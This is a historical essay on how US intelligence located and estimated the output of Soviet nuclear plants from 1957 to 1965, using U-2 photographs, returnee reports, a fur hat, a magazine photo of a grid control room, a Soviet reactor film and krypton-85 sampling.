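The August flights started from bases south of the Soviet Union, whose air defences were weaker in the south than in the west. An interagency committee ranked the targets, and on 27 May 1957 it listed the atomic sites near Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk and the test site near Semipalatinsk among the main ones. Planners built each route around one or two main targets and added lesser ones along the way. Lowenhaupt wrote his briefs on the nuclear targets in a secure office called the Blue Room.

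### Three reports and a fur hat

Tomsk-7 was the hardest of his main targets. The Soviet government had closed Tomsk to foreigners in January 1952, and attachés could not photograph the site from the Trans-Siberian Railway, as they had a uranium plant at Novosibirsk. Tomsk-7 was also at the limit of the U-2's range, so a pilot could not spend time looking for it. By the summer of 1957, the only usable evidence was three reports from returnees and the analysis of a fur hat.

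The most recent report came from an ethnic German who said he had worked in Tomsk as a blacksmith in 1955. He said local people joked that the town should be called "Atomsk". He knew of no atomic plant himself, but he had heard rumours of a secret underground one north-east of the Tomsk II railway station.

Another ethnic German told a British interrogator about an enterprise known as the Post Box, which he had heard made "fillings for atomic weapons". He had seen its personnel office, a large building with bars on every window. He had once taken the enterprise's bus north from Tomsk II to visit a friend in an asylum at the edge of a prohibited area. Trains were carrying coal, wood and building materials into the area, and six to eight kilometres north of the station he saw three tall chimneys giving off black smoke. The interrogator noted that the man had a very poor memory, seemed to be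 mentally ill and was preoccupied with emigrating to Canada.

Lowenhaupt thought that neither report inspired confidence. That is fair about the rumours, but the second man had also seen things for himself. He could have remembered which way the bus went even if he was wrong about what the factory made, and the prohibited area he described lay in the same direction as the one in the third report.

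The third witness was a German prisoner of war who worked as a tailor in 1949 near Beloborodovo, a village about 12 kilometres north of Tomsk. That April or May, some 12,000 convict labourers passed through the local camp's bath and delousing station within eight days, then went to work in a fenced area between his workshop and the next village, Iglakovo. The construction officers came to him for uniform fittings, and he learned that they had just finished a large job in Tallinn. He noticed that the guards belonged to a different organisation and kept apart from the builders, which was consistent with the security police's role at atomic sites.

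The tailor's account was eight years old, and he had only his supervisor's word that the fenced area was for an atomic plant. But he had watched the project start, he could say exactly where, and 12,000 labourers meant it was very large.

In the summer of 1956, a CIA scientific officer, John Craig, obtained a fur hat from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. AFOAT-1 analysed it with the help of the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories and found 50 parts per billion of uranium on the outside of the fur, which connected the city with atomic work.

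The uranium on the hat contained slightly but definitely more uranium-235 than the 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium practically everywhere on Earth, so some of it must have come from an enrichment plant. The amount of uranium proved nothing, because ordinary soil contains uranium and a hat collects dust. Soil dust would also have diluted the enriched uranium, so the small excess did not show how far the plant enriched its product. If one part in a hundred of the uranium had been weapons-grade, at 90 per cent uranium-235, and the rest natural, the mixture would have contained only 1.6 per cent.

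The laboratories found no uranium-236. This isotope forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, which happens about one time in seven in a reactor, and natural uranium contains almost none. Its absence meant that the uranium had been enriched directly from natural uranium, and was not bomb fallout or material that had been through a reactor.

The other tests were also negative. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel might have left plutonium or radioactive iodine on the hat, and a plant making lithium-6 for hydrogen bombs might have left lithium with an unnatural mix of isotopes. The iodine result was probably the weakest evidence of the three. Iodine-131, the isotope that plutonium extraction plants are best known for releasing, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about a thousandth is left after 80 days. Little would have remained on the hat unless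 it had left Tomsk only a few weeks before the test.

Lowenhaupt considered one other explanation, that workers at Tomsk were shaping warhead parts from uranium enriched elsewhere. He rejected it because the project seemed far too large for that. His target brief described a uranium enrichment plant, centred on the place where the tailor had seen the prisoners go to work.

### The photographs of Tomsk-7

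A U-2 photographed the site in clear weather on 21 August 1957, confirming the location the tailor had given. (Accounts of several of these flights differ by a day, probably because a morning take-off in Asia fell on the previous evening in Washington.) The CIA director, Allen Dulles, was reportedly delighted that his analysts had been right about an atomic site in Siberia.

The installation covered about 100 square kilometres. A square of that area would be 10 kilometres across, wider than the strip the U-2 photographed best, so a much larger error in the aiming point would have left out some of the plants. A power station of about 400 megawatts stood on the western edge and was being enlarged. The gaseous diffusion buildings, four working and a fifth unfinished, were east of it. The reactors were on the far eastern side, and an unfinished plutonium extraction plant was in the north-east.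 According to the mission report, no atomic site in the West combined so many processes.

The brief had been right about the enrichment plant but had missed the reactors and the plutonium plant, because Lowenhaupt had used the negative results from the hat to judge what the Soviet Union was building. Those results were accurate, but only for what had escaped into the air by 1956. The hat had left Tomsk by that summer, and the plutonium plant was still incomplete a year later, so the plant could not have put plutonium on it. A reactor's fuel also normally keeps its plutonium sealed inside until workers dissolve it.

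His mistake made no difference to the flight, because the pilot only needed to know where to go. Without the photographs, it might have mattered a great deal, because an analyst working from the hat alone would have left a major plutonium centre out of the estimates.

Lowenhaupt had expected to learn a great deal from a picture of such a plant, but interpreters and consultants needed months to work out what they were looking at, because Soviet engineers had designed their plants from scratch and the buildings did not look like American ones. The mission report listed two reactors, but the site had one in operation and two more under construction. The enrichment plant was about a sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which used about 2,000 megawatts. In proportion, it would have needed about 330 megawatts, which the power station next door could have supplied.

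The photographs also did not show when each plant had started. In the spring of 1958 the CIA talked to a defector who had served there in a military construction brigade from July 1955 to February 1956. He filled in much of the timetable and gave the address, Post Box 5, Tomsk, and the name of the new town, Berezki, or Birch Woods.

### Other atomic targets

Lowenhaupt's account of the lesser targets shows how much the quality of the cue varied.

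| Target | What analysts had to go on | Result of the August 1957 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal plant, Novosibirsk | Defectors and German scientists, plus attachés' photographs from the railway; location known to within 800 metres | Clear pictures of a large plant, with what was probably a lithium plant under construction |
| Uranium mills in and near the Fergana Valley | A refugee who had driven a bread truck to each of them | Good pictures of the mining area around Taboshar |
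| Uranium mill at Kadzhi-Say, Lake Issyk-Kul | Poor information that put it at the wrong end of the lake | Photographed anyway |
| Uranium mines at Bystrovka | Poor information on the location | On the film, but nobody found them for another year |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Balloon photographs | Hidden by cloud |

The refugee with the bread truck had drawn maps for his interrogators. He had swapped north and south east of the point where the Syr Darya river turns north, but the area to the west was correctly oriented. Returned prisoners confirmed several of his locations, and the CIA resettled him in Brazil. The CIA (1957) described the 28 August flight's coverage of Taboshar as excellent and noted many small mining towns and a probable ore-processing plant.

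The mines at Bystrovka were easy to miss in the photographs because interpreters had thousands of frames to search and did not know which ones to check.

### A test site found by averaging

Analysts knew the Soviet Union had exploded more than twenty nuclear devices near Semipalatinsk, but they could not locate any of the explosions to within 50 kilometres. Lowenhaupt asked Donald Rock of AFOAT-1 to average the seismic estimates of the positions of the five largest. The average position was in the desert well west of the city, and the map showed nothing near it but the names of a few salt lakes.

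Averaging helps because errors in different directions partly cancel out. If five measurements each have a random error of 50 kilometres, the error of their average is 50 divided by the square root of 5, or about 22 kilometres. That is still much more than the 4 kilometres that the U-2's best photographs covered on either side of its track. Averaging also does not reduce errors that all five measurements share, such as a wrong assumption about how fast the waves travel through the rock. The planners needed some luck, though the large size of the test area improved their chances.

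They used Semipalatinsk and Karaganda as waypoints and bent the route between them to pass over Rock's point. They left the test site out of the flight plan for secrecy. On 22 August the U-2 flew directly over it. The pilot knew the American test site in Nevada from the air and recognised what he saw, including a tower with a device on top. Four hours later, a Soviet aircraft dropped a half-megaton bomb there. The U-2 had already photographed the bomb and the aircraft on the ground at Semipalatinsk airfield. The device on the tower did not explode until 13 September. Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the danger of flying into a nuclear test.

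His memory of the location is a little off. He puts Rock's point 70 miles (110 kilometres) west of Semipalatinsk, but also a third of the way to Karaganda, which would be about 170 kilometres. The longer distance is probably right. The CIA's *Mission Coverage Summary* (1957) for another flight that week records a large cross inside a triangle, seen through heavy cloud about 165 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. The shape was very probably a marker on the test site.

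### Sary Shagan and Tyuratam

The same flight that found the test site also photographed a modern town of about 20,000 people beside Lake Balkhash. It was the headquarters of Sary Shagan, the range where the Soviet Union was developing missile defences. Lowenhaupt calls the town previously unknown and "a real find". According to the CIA's history, however, the aircraft was flying a search pattern over the western end of the lake, looking for a missile-related installation, so somebody evidently had a clue that there was something in the area.

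Planners also knew only that the Soviet Union was testing its intercontinental missiles somewhere east of the Aral Sea. On 5 August the pilot searched for the range by following the railway lines, since such large rockets and their fuel had to arrive by rail. He found it but did not fly directly over it, so he photographed it at a slant. The CIA's *AQUATONE Briefing Paper* (1957) told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that cloud obscured what was probably the launching area.

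On 26 August Moscow announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. Two days later a second U-2 flew over the range and took clear pictures from directly above. Interpreters found only one launch pad. One of them, Dino Brugioni, took a name for the site from a German wartime map, which marked a settlement called Tyuratam. The Soviet government called the range Baykonur, after a town more than 300 kilometres away.

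In July 1959 Tyuratam still had only one working launch pad, with two more under construction. By then Khrushchev was claiming intercontinental missiles were in serial production, and many Americans believed in a "missile gap". In the CIA's *Annex to the Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel* (1959), a group of advisers called U-2 photography "the only reliable means" of locating Soviet missile sites and asked for more coverage of railway lines. Dulles made the same argument in early 1960, because analysts thought the first Soviet intercontinental missile was too big to deploy away from a railway.

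A U-2 flight in February 1960 found no missile sites. The Air Force still maintained that as many as 100 missiles might be in service, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy doubted that there were any. Following railways was a good way to find missile ranges, but a handful of flights could not rule out missiles along the rest of the rail network.

### Clouds and roofs

The flight to Krasnoyarsk-26 was one of the clearest failures of August 1957. The aircraft got there and back, but heavy cloud covered the ground, and a CIA mission log lists the result as "Poor". Another flight that month failed because its camera broke down after 125 exposures. The whole series had seven flights over the Soviet Union, so each failure left a large gap, and Eisenhower might not allow a second try for years.

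Human error could also waste part of a flight. In October 1957 a pilot heading for the naval bases around Murmansk thought he was burning fuel much too fast and cut a corner off his route. According to Welzenbach and Galyean, a crewman had set the fuel counter 35 gallons too low before take-off. The section he skipped was under cloud anyway.

Photographs showed only the outside of buildings, so analysts sometimes could not tell what a facility was for. A 1956 flight photographed one at Mozhaysk, west of Moscow, that neither atomic nor missile engineers could explain. More than a year later, the CIA still could not tell the Joint Chiefs whether it belonged to the atomic programme, the missile programme or neither. Interpreters studying the August 1957 film listed pages of "unidentified" installations, including an isolated one in the desert with at least eight T-shaped trenches that seemed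 to point towards the same spot.

Analysts eventually solved some of these puzzles. On 1 March 1958 a U-2 photographed a strange structure at Malaya Sazanka in the Soviet Far East, which they decided was for joining nuclear devices to their detonators. But they were much less likely to notice a change of process inside a building they thought they understood. When a U-2 photographed Sverdlovsk-44 in 1959, the first centrifuges had been running there for two years. Bukharin points out that American analysts still considered significant production by centrifuge unlikely in a 1964 estimate.

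### The Urals and the loss of Powers's aircraft

The oldest and most important plants were in the Urals, and the August 1957 flights had not covered them. In its briefing to the Joint Chiefs that month, the CIA named Sverdlovsk-44, Sverdlovsk-45 and Chelyabinsk-40 as sites it still needed to photograph. It hoped to learn how much electricity and cooling water the sites used and how the Russians were expanding them. After a Soviet protest in March 1958, Eisenhower stopped all flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, so the CIA had to wait nearly two years from the briefing to photograph the sites.

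The next flight crossed the Urals on 9 July 1959 and went on to Tyuratam. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, reports that it photographed both Sverdlovsk sites. The pictures of Sverdlovsk-44 confirmed most of what his colleague had deduced about its electricity supply from a censored magazine photograph. Sverdlovsk-45, which had puzzled analysts since the Germans came home, turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Cloud covered Chelyabinsk-40.

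By early 1960 the flights were becoming much more dangerous. In March, Air Force experts warned that the new Soviet SA-2 missile had a high probability of hitting an aircraft at an altitude of 21 kilometres if the missile crew had enough warning. On 9 April Soviet radar picked up a U-2 very early in its flight. The aircraft escaped, and Moscow did not protest, which Eisenhower's science adviser later described as practically an invitation to come back. The CIA's history criticises Richard Bissell, who ran the programme, for not recommending an end to the flights then. It attributes the decision to overconfidence and the pressure for evidence on missiles.

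Eisenhower allowed one more flight but set a deadline of 1 May, because he was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris on 16 May. Bad weather delayed the flight until that day. Earlier U-2s had gone no more than halfway across the Soviet Union before turning back, but Francis Gary Powers was to cross it from Pakistan to Norway. His planned route passed over Tyuratam, Chelyabinsk-40 and Sverdlovsk, then over suspected missile sites in the north.

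The first of May was a Soviet holiday with little air traffic, so radar operators could easily track the U-2, which they detected before it crossed the border. Four and a half hours into the flight, an SA-2 missile exploded just behind it near Sverdlovsk. Planners always routed the aircraft around known missile batteries, but they had not known about this one. Powers parachuted out and survived, and the Soviet government tried him and displayed the wreckage. Eisenhower ended the overflights, and the Paris summit collapsed.

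This flight took place on 1 May 1960, as CIA records and the timing of the failed summit show, but Bukharin mistakenly dates it to 1961. He also writes that Powers's aircraft was the first to fly over the Chelyabinsk-40 complex in almost 15 years of operation, although the complex had been producing plutonium for less than 12 years. The claim to be first is doubtful too, because Lowenhaupt's remark about cloud implies that the July 1959 flight came within camera range of the site, though not necessarily directly over it. Bukharin may still be right that no U-2 had photographed the plant before. Powers probably photographed it on his way to Sverdlovsk, but his film never reached Washington, and the U-2 programme apparently ended without a clear picture of the oldest Soviet plutonium plant.

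## Estimating output from electricity, photographs and a film, 1958 to 1965

By 1958 the CIA knew where most of the large Soviet nuclear plants were, but it could only guess how much they made. Analysts couldn't count the uranium or plutonium directly, so they used measurements that rose and fell with production, such as electricity for enrichment plants and heat for reactors. Aircraft also sampled the air for krypton-85 from the plants that extracted plutonium.

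Two groups at the CIA tried to estimate how much electricity the atomic plants used. The economists estimated how much energy a region generated, subtracted what its ordinary factories and towns consumed, and attributed the rest to the atomic plants. A small error in either total could be large relative to the difference. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of power around Boston for the Boston Edison Company, traced the lines that fed each plant and tried to work out how many megawatts they carried. This approach suited diffusion plants because they run day and night at a steady load. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable figures.

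### The control room in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government treated the Urals power system as secret. Reeves had only two serious descriptions of the whole network, both in reports that German intelligence had prepared for the general staff in 1944. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a popular illustrated magazine. The photograph was of the Sverdlovsk control room of the Urals grid, with a large diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines on the wall. A censor had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped out part of the diagram.

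Reeves thought there was too little left to work with. He had never seen a Russian control room and knew of nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols. Lowenhaupt argued with him for days and, by his own account, lost nearly every argument. But in arguing, they worked out that they needed to know whether the diagram covered only Sverdlovsk or the whole Urals, which way was north, and whether a dot meant a switch, a transformer or a generator. Reeves could estimate directly how much power each substation handled if the dots on the substation panels were transformers, but if they were switches, he would have to calculate it from the number of lines and the output of the power stations at the other end.

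Reeves made the breakthrough when he recognised that a long panel in the lower left corner represented the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Kama was unusual in having 24 small generators. A meter in the foreground hid the number of generators on the panel, but he knew the layout of the station's transmission lines from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.

From Kama, Reeves could follow the lines to other panels. Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. A third line ran there from the South Urals power station outside Chelyabinsk. The panel where the three lines met therefore had to be South Substation, and the panel at the other end of the third line had to be the South Urals station. That panel had eight dots where he expected generators, and a British delegation had counted eight generators at the station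 in 1957. The delegation had also counted five at a station north of Sverdlovsk, whose panel had five dots. The diagram evidently covered the whole Urals, with north on the left and south on the right.

Reeves needed another three months to identify everything in the picture and two more to work out what it implied. He later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners, 4 reports of delegation visits and about 25 local photographs. He was also lucky that a second copy of the *Ogonyok* picture turned up, cropped slightly higher, from which he inferred a 220-kilovolt substation at Sverdlovsk-44. Late in 1958 a Soviet publisher brought out a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals, with a diagram of the network as it was in 1945.

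Reeves did not know where South Substation was to within 32 kilometres, and he had to consider that the name might be a cover for the enrichment plant's own substation, north of Sverdlovsk. A photograph from a Genetrix balloon showed the lines from Kama running through the forest much farther south than he expected, so South Substation was well south of the city and could not be the enrichment plant's. From the width of a clearing in another balloon photograph, Reeves judged that it probably held two 110-kilovolt lines.

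The anniversary book also helped Reeves trace a missing power line. The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines "to Sverdlovsk" from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, next to Sverdlovsk-45, but the diagram showed only one entering the city from the north. The book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles (164 kilometres). Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and found that it ended at Sverdlovsk-44. The second line had to end there too, with only one line continuing to the city. Photographs from a balloon recovered from the sea off Iceland later showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

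In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Sverdlovsk-44 received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent, through seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines. This was about half what Oak Ridge used, and four times what Sverdlovsk-44 had drawn in 1953. He put Chelyabinsk-40 at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 per cent, and Sverdlovsk-45 at up to 100 megawatts.

After the U-2 flight of July 1959, analysts concluded that Reeves's estimate for Sverdlovsk-44 was only about 10 per cent too high, which would put the true figure at about 910 megawatts. They had no meter reading, so they checked his estimate against a second one made from photographs of the plant's electrical equipment. Still, the two estimates had largely separate sources, and the difference was within the margin Reeves had given. The photographs also showed that the dots nearest the transmission lines were switches, so he had been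 right to base his calculation on lines and generators.

### A reactor on film

Electricity use was much less useful for estimating a plutonium plant's output, because a reactor uses electricity mainly to pump water, and the plutonium it makes depends on how much heat it produces. The best evidence of that heat came from the Russians themselves.

In September 1958, halfway through a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Soviet delegation announced that a nuclear power station had just started "somewhere in Siberia", and showed a film about it. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt describes how the CIA turned the film into a technical description of a Soviet plutonium reactor. He had memorised the U-2 photographs of Tomsk-7 because he could not take them to Geneva, and within seconds he worked out where the cameraman had stood to film the opening view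 of the reactor area. When an American scientist asked where the station was, the Russians did not answer, pleading translation difficulties.

According to the Soviet delegation, the reactor held 200 tonnes of natural uranium in a graphite core. It converted 22 per cent of its heat into electricity, producing 100 megawatts. The rest of the heat had to be removed, and the film showed large cooling towers.

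Lowenhaupt used the cooling towers to check the Russian figure. Towers of similar size stood at a coal-fired power station in Tomsk, and according to Soviet technical literature, each removed 200 to 220 megawatts of heat. In 1957 the U-2 had photographed six towers under construction at Tomsk-7, presumably three for each of two reactors. Three towers would remove at least 600 megawatts. Adding the 100 megawatts of electricity gives a total of 700 and an efficiency of 14 per cent, which Lowenhaupt rounded to 15. At 22 per cent, the reactor would have had only about 355 megawatts of heat to remove, and two towers would have been enough.

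American scientists who had seen the film counted anywhere from two to five towers, so Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four. He took the fourth to be a spare, which was plausible but also convenient for his estimate. If all four had been working at full capacity, the efficiency would have been only 11 per cent. The Russian figure was too high whether or not the fourth tower was in use.

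It soon became clear that the Russians did not intend to give anyone a copy of the film. Charles Reichardt, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of intelligence, enlisted reactor engineers from an American firm under contract to the CIA. They divided the power station among themselves so that each watched for particular equipment, and they photographed the screen with two Leica cameras and very fast film. Lowenhaupt had insisted that this could not work. The Russians later released parts of the film but left out most of the soundtrack and many of the more interesting shots, and several of the photographs taken in the cinema became crucial.

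### Windows, shadows and a gauge

Back in Washington, Frank McKeon of the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence began with the pictures of the reactor's control panels. He had bought equipment for the Hanford reactors during the war, so he understood pumps and instruments, though he had no training in reactor physics. From the panels he counted 2,100 positions for fuel rods, 20 control rods and 20 safety rods.

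McKeon next needed to find the size of the core. Photographs show only proportions unless they include an object of known size, and he spent many hours looking for one without success. But he had an aerial photograph from which interpreters had measured the outside of the reactor hall. If he could work out which wall appeared in an interior picture, he could use the building's measurements to set the scale.

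One picture showed a fuel rod hanging against a wall with windows. Shadows on the wall sloped downwards, which suggested sunlight, because the film crew probably would not have placed floodlights to cast them that way. McKeon reasoned that at 57 degrees north the sun could not shine in from the north, so this had to be late afternoon light coming through a west window onto the north wall. That wall seemed to be missing a window, and the aerial photograph showed a square tower blocking the spot where it would have been.

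Government photo-interpreters then calculated the dimensions:

1. The hall was 38.4 metres long on the outside. Allowing 3.7 metres for walls and eaves left 34.7 metres.
2. The arrangement of windows implied seven equal spaces between steel beams, so each was about 5 metres wide.
3. Using the beams, they worked out how far the hanging fuel rod was from the corner of the room. The rod, an air vent below it and the floor appeared in overlapping pictures, so they could carry the scale from one picture to the next until they reached the top of the reactor.
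4. The reactor came out at 11.3 metres across, with 26 square blocks in a row, each 43 centimetres wide. Each block covered four fuel rods, so the rods were about 22 centimetres apart.

The result was close to the spacing of about 20 centimetres that American experts expected in a graphite reactor of this kind. A circle 26 blocks across has room for about 530 blocks, or 2,120 rods, which is also close to the 2,100 McKeon had counted on the control panels.

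The interpreters also checked their method against the width of the building. The reactor, the space on either side of it and the walls added up to 27 metres, the same as in the aerial photograph. This is weaker confirmation than Lowenhaupt suggests, because the interpreters had assumed that the space on the south side was as wide as the space on the north.

McKeon worked out the height of the core from one of the cinema photographs, in which he could read the scale of a gauge showing how far a control rod had moved. The scale went up to 7.5 metres, and a control rod has to travel the full height of the core, so the core was about 7.5 metres high. He could then calculate the thickness of the fuel. Two hundred tonnes of uranium divided among 2,100 rods is 95 kilograms each, and a 7.5-metre rod of uranium metal of that weight is about 3 centimetres thick. Hanford used fuel of much the same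 size.

This last step relied on the Russians' own figure of 200 tonnes, although they had just exaggerated the reactor's efficiency. The result was sensible, so the figure was probably true. McKeon was wrong about the mechanism that moved the control rods, which turned out to be simpler than he thought.

Jack Lundin, a physical chemist, took over the analysis and asked Reeves to identify the turbines. Reeves knew that Soviet builders spaced the beams of turbine halls 6 metres apart, which gave him a scale for the pictures. After days of searching Soviet engineering literature, he found the matching machine in a November 1957 journal. It was the low-pressure end of a turbine made in Kharkov, which generated 32 megawatts of electricity from 298 tonnes of steam an hour. That much steam gives up roughly 210 megawatts of heat, so the efficiency was again about 15 per cent, though Lundin and Reeves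 settled on 14. There was no sign of the high-pressure turbine that a more efficient station would have had.

A less efficient reactor has to produce more heat to generate the same amount of electricity, and its plutonium output rises in proportion to the heat. To generate 100 megawatts of electricity, a reactor has to produce 455 megawatts of heat at 22 per cent efficiency and about 700 at 14 per cent.

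The figure of 700 megawatts assumed that the operators recirculated the same hot water. But in the 1957 photographs, analysts had noticed a pipe for discharging water from the reactor's main pumphouse. The operators could instead have kept feeding in cold water and discharging it after it had made steam. Heating cold water takes far more energy, and Lundin calculated that the reactor would then produce 1,700 megawatts of heat for the same 100 megawatts of electricity.

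Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) calculate in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* that reactors making a tonne of plutonium a year give off about 3,000 megawatts of heat on average. By that ratio, the Siberian reactor would make about 230 or 570 kilograms a year, depending on its operating mode. Lowenhaupt was justly proud of having deduced the reactor's characteristics "with very great precision", but the film could not show which mode the Russians would use. The higher figure looks closer to later practice, since *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993) assumes 2,000 megawatts for each of the two reactors then operating at Tomsk-7, but that assumption does not show how they ran in 1958.

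### Krypton-85 and the plutonium total

Measuring reactors one at a time also left out any that analysts had not found. Krypton-85 offered a way to estimate the whole country's plutonium output. Uranium atoms produce it when they split, and it stays in the fuel until a plant cuts the rods open and dissolves them. As early as July 1950, Hanford Site's *Feasibility survey* (1950), a study of removing krypton from the American plant's exhaust, noted that krypton production was directly proportional to plutonium production and that air samples taken far away could reveal both.

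Krypton-85 suits this purpose because it hardly reacts with anything, so filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out of the air. Its half-life is 10.8 years, so unlike iodine-131 it accumulates in the air. Putting reactors inside a mountain, as at Krasnoyarsk-26, would not have helped to hide the krypton, since the extraction plant still had to release its gases.

*Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) traces the krypton method from a trial at Hanford in 1949, Operation Bluenose, to secret British flights over the Soviet Union. Canberra bombers carried compressors that filled bottles with air, usually from above 6 kilometres, and British laboratories measured the krypton in it. Schoeppner writes that the aircraft were based in Australia, but with a range of about 5,800 kilometres they must have refuelled much closer to the Soviet border. The programme ended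 in 1958, when Britain and the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for almost any war plan. The Royal Air Force and later American U-2s continued similar sampling well into the 1960s, and the Americans also put samplers in their consulates.

The calculation itself is simple:

Soviet krypton = krypton in the atmosphere − krypton from bomb tests − krypton from other countries' plants

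Soviet plutonium = Soviet krypton ÷ krypton released per kilogram of plutonium

The analyst first has to correct each amount for radioactive decay. The Americans knew how much plutonium they had made, so they could calculate their own contribution fairly accurately. Albright and colleagues did the same calculation with published measurements and found that by the end of 1984 the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States. They concluded from this that the two countries' stocks of weapons plutonium were roughly comparable.

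Subtracting other countries' releases from the total magnifies errors, just as subtraction did for the CIA's economists. Laboratories can now measure krypton-85 to within about 3 per cent, according to *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology*. If the Soviet share is half the total, a 3 per cent error in the total becomes a 6 per cent error in the Soviet share, and any errors in the figures for other countries add to that.

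The amount of krypton per kilogram of plutonium is also uncertain, because it depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stayed in it. Schoeppner gives about 17 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) for fuel from a heavy-water reactor making weapons plutonium, and at least 32 for typical power-station fuel. An analyst who mistook power-station fuel for weapons fuel would overestimate the plutonium nearly twofold. Fuel stored for five years before processing loses 27 per cent of its krypton, which would make the plutonium estimate too low by the same proportion. A plant could also trap the gas by cooling it until it liquefies, but this is difficult and expensive, and Schoeppner believes no existing plant does it.

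Samples also have to represent the atmosphere as a whole. Wind carries air around the globe at middle latitudes within a few weeks, but exchange between the northern and southern hemispheres takes about a year. A sample taken too close to a plant may contain a fresh plume, which would lead the analyst to overestimate the total. This was one reason aircraft collected samples at high altitude, where the gas had had about a week to mix.

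Lehman (2016), in *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy, 1940-1964*, calls the resulting data on Soviet plutonium "remarkably accurate". American officials at the time seem to have been less sure. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American estimate from about 1961, reports that the evidence led to differing estimates of plutonium production. Krypton sampling did at least set limits on the total without anyone having to find the plants.

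### From megawatts to enriched uranium

Enrichment plants have no equivalent of krypton-85. Even in 1985, Albright and colleagues found that public information gave "no clues" to the size of the Soviet stock of weapons-grade uranium. American intelligence had the electricity figures. Lowenhaupt stated without qualification that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes, but this is true only as long as the machines stay the same.

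To get from power to uranium, an analyst has to know how much enrichment the plant does with each unit of electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of the two kinds of uranium a plant has done, whatever method it uses. The work needed to make a quantity P of product from a quantity F of natural uranium, leaving a quantity T of depleted waste, is:

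SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Quantities are in kilograms, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. V is a standard function, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). If the product is 90 per cent uranium-235 and the waste is 0.3 per cent, one kilogram of product takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 SWU.

The electricity needed per SWU can be estimated from the American plants. Albright and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the three American diffusion plants together made about 80 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year. Oak Ridge used about 2,000 megawatts. If each of the other two used as much, the total was about 6,000 megawatts, or 52.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing this by 80,000 kilograms, and then by 193 SWU per kilogram, gives about 3,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

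A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At the American rate, Sverdlovsk-44 could have done about 2.6 million SWU and made 13 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so this would be enough for about 530 weapons a year.

But Sverdlovsk-44 may not have worked at the American rate. By 1951, newer machinery had raised the work the plant did with each unit of electricity 2.4-fold. The table uses that ratio to show how much the output estimate could change. It also includes a somewhat better diffusion plant and, for comparison, a centrifuge plant. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does. The early Soviet ones probably used more, so the table assumes a twentieth.

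| Assumed efficiency | Kilowatt-hours per SWU | SWU a year from 1,000 MW | Weapons-grade uranium a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 2.4 times less efficient than the American plants | 8,200 | 1.1 million | 5.6 tonnes |
| Diffusion at the American rate | 3,400 | 2.6 million | 13 tonnes |
| Diffusion using a quarter less electricity | 2,550 | 3.4 million | 18 tonnes |
| Centrifuges using a twentieth of the American rate | 170 | 51 million | 270 tonnes |

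At the American rate, Reeves's margin of 15 per cent gives a range of only about 11 to 15 tonnes. Uncertainty about efficiency gives a range of 5.6 to 18 tonnes, even if every machine is a diffusion machine. If the Russians had left 0.2 per cent uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3, the same work would have produced 11 tonnes and used about a fifth less natural uranium for each kilogram of product. Analysts could not determine the type of machine, its efficiency or the uranium-235 left in the waste from the power lines.

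The official forecasts depended on the same assumption. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* gives a total of 76 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by mid-1961 and about 285 tonnes by mid-1966, an average increase of 42 tonnes a year. Producing that much would take about 3,100 megawatts at the American rate and about 7,500 at the lowest efficiency in the table.

In 1965, Bukharin reports, American analysts considered their figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate, but their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of production, very uncertain. To improve those estimates, they would have needed to know how the machines worked and how the Russians ran them. Their last information on this had come from the Germans, who had returned home ten years earlier.

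### The centrifuges nobody saw

By 1965 the analysts were also wrong about what kind of machines the Russians were using. The Russians had begun using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. A pilot centrifuge plant opened at Sverdlovsk-44 in 1957, the year before Reeves looked at his copy of *Ogonyok*. The first part of a much larger industrial plant was running there by 1962, and the whole plant was running by 1964.

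The National Intelligence Estimate of 16 July 1964 still judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. The reasoning was presumably that a country with so much diffusion capacity had no need for another method. But centrifuges use much less electricity than diffusion plants, so a country with a large diffusion complex has more to gain from them than a country with a small one.

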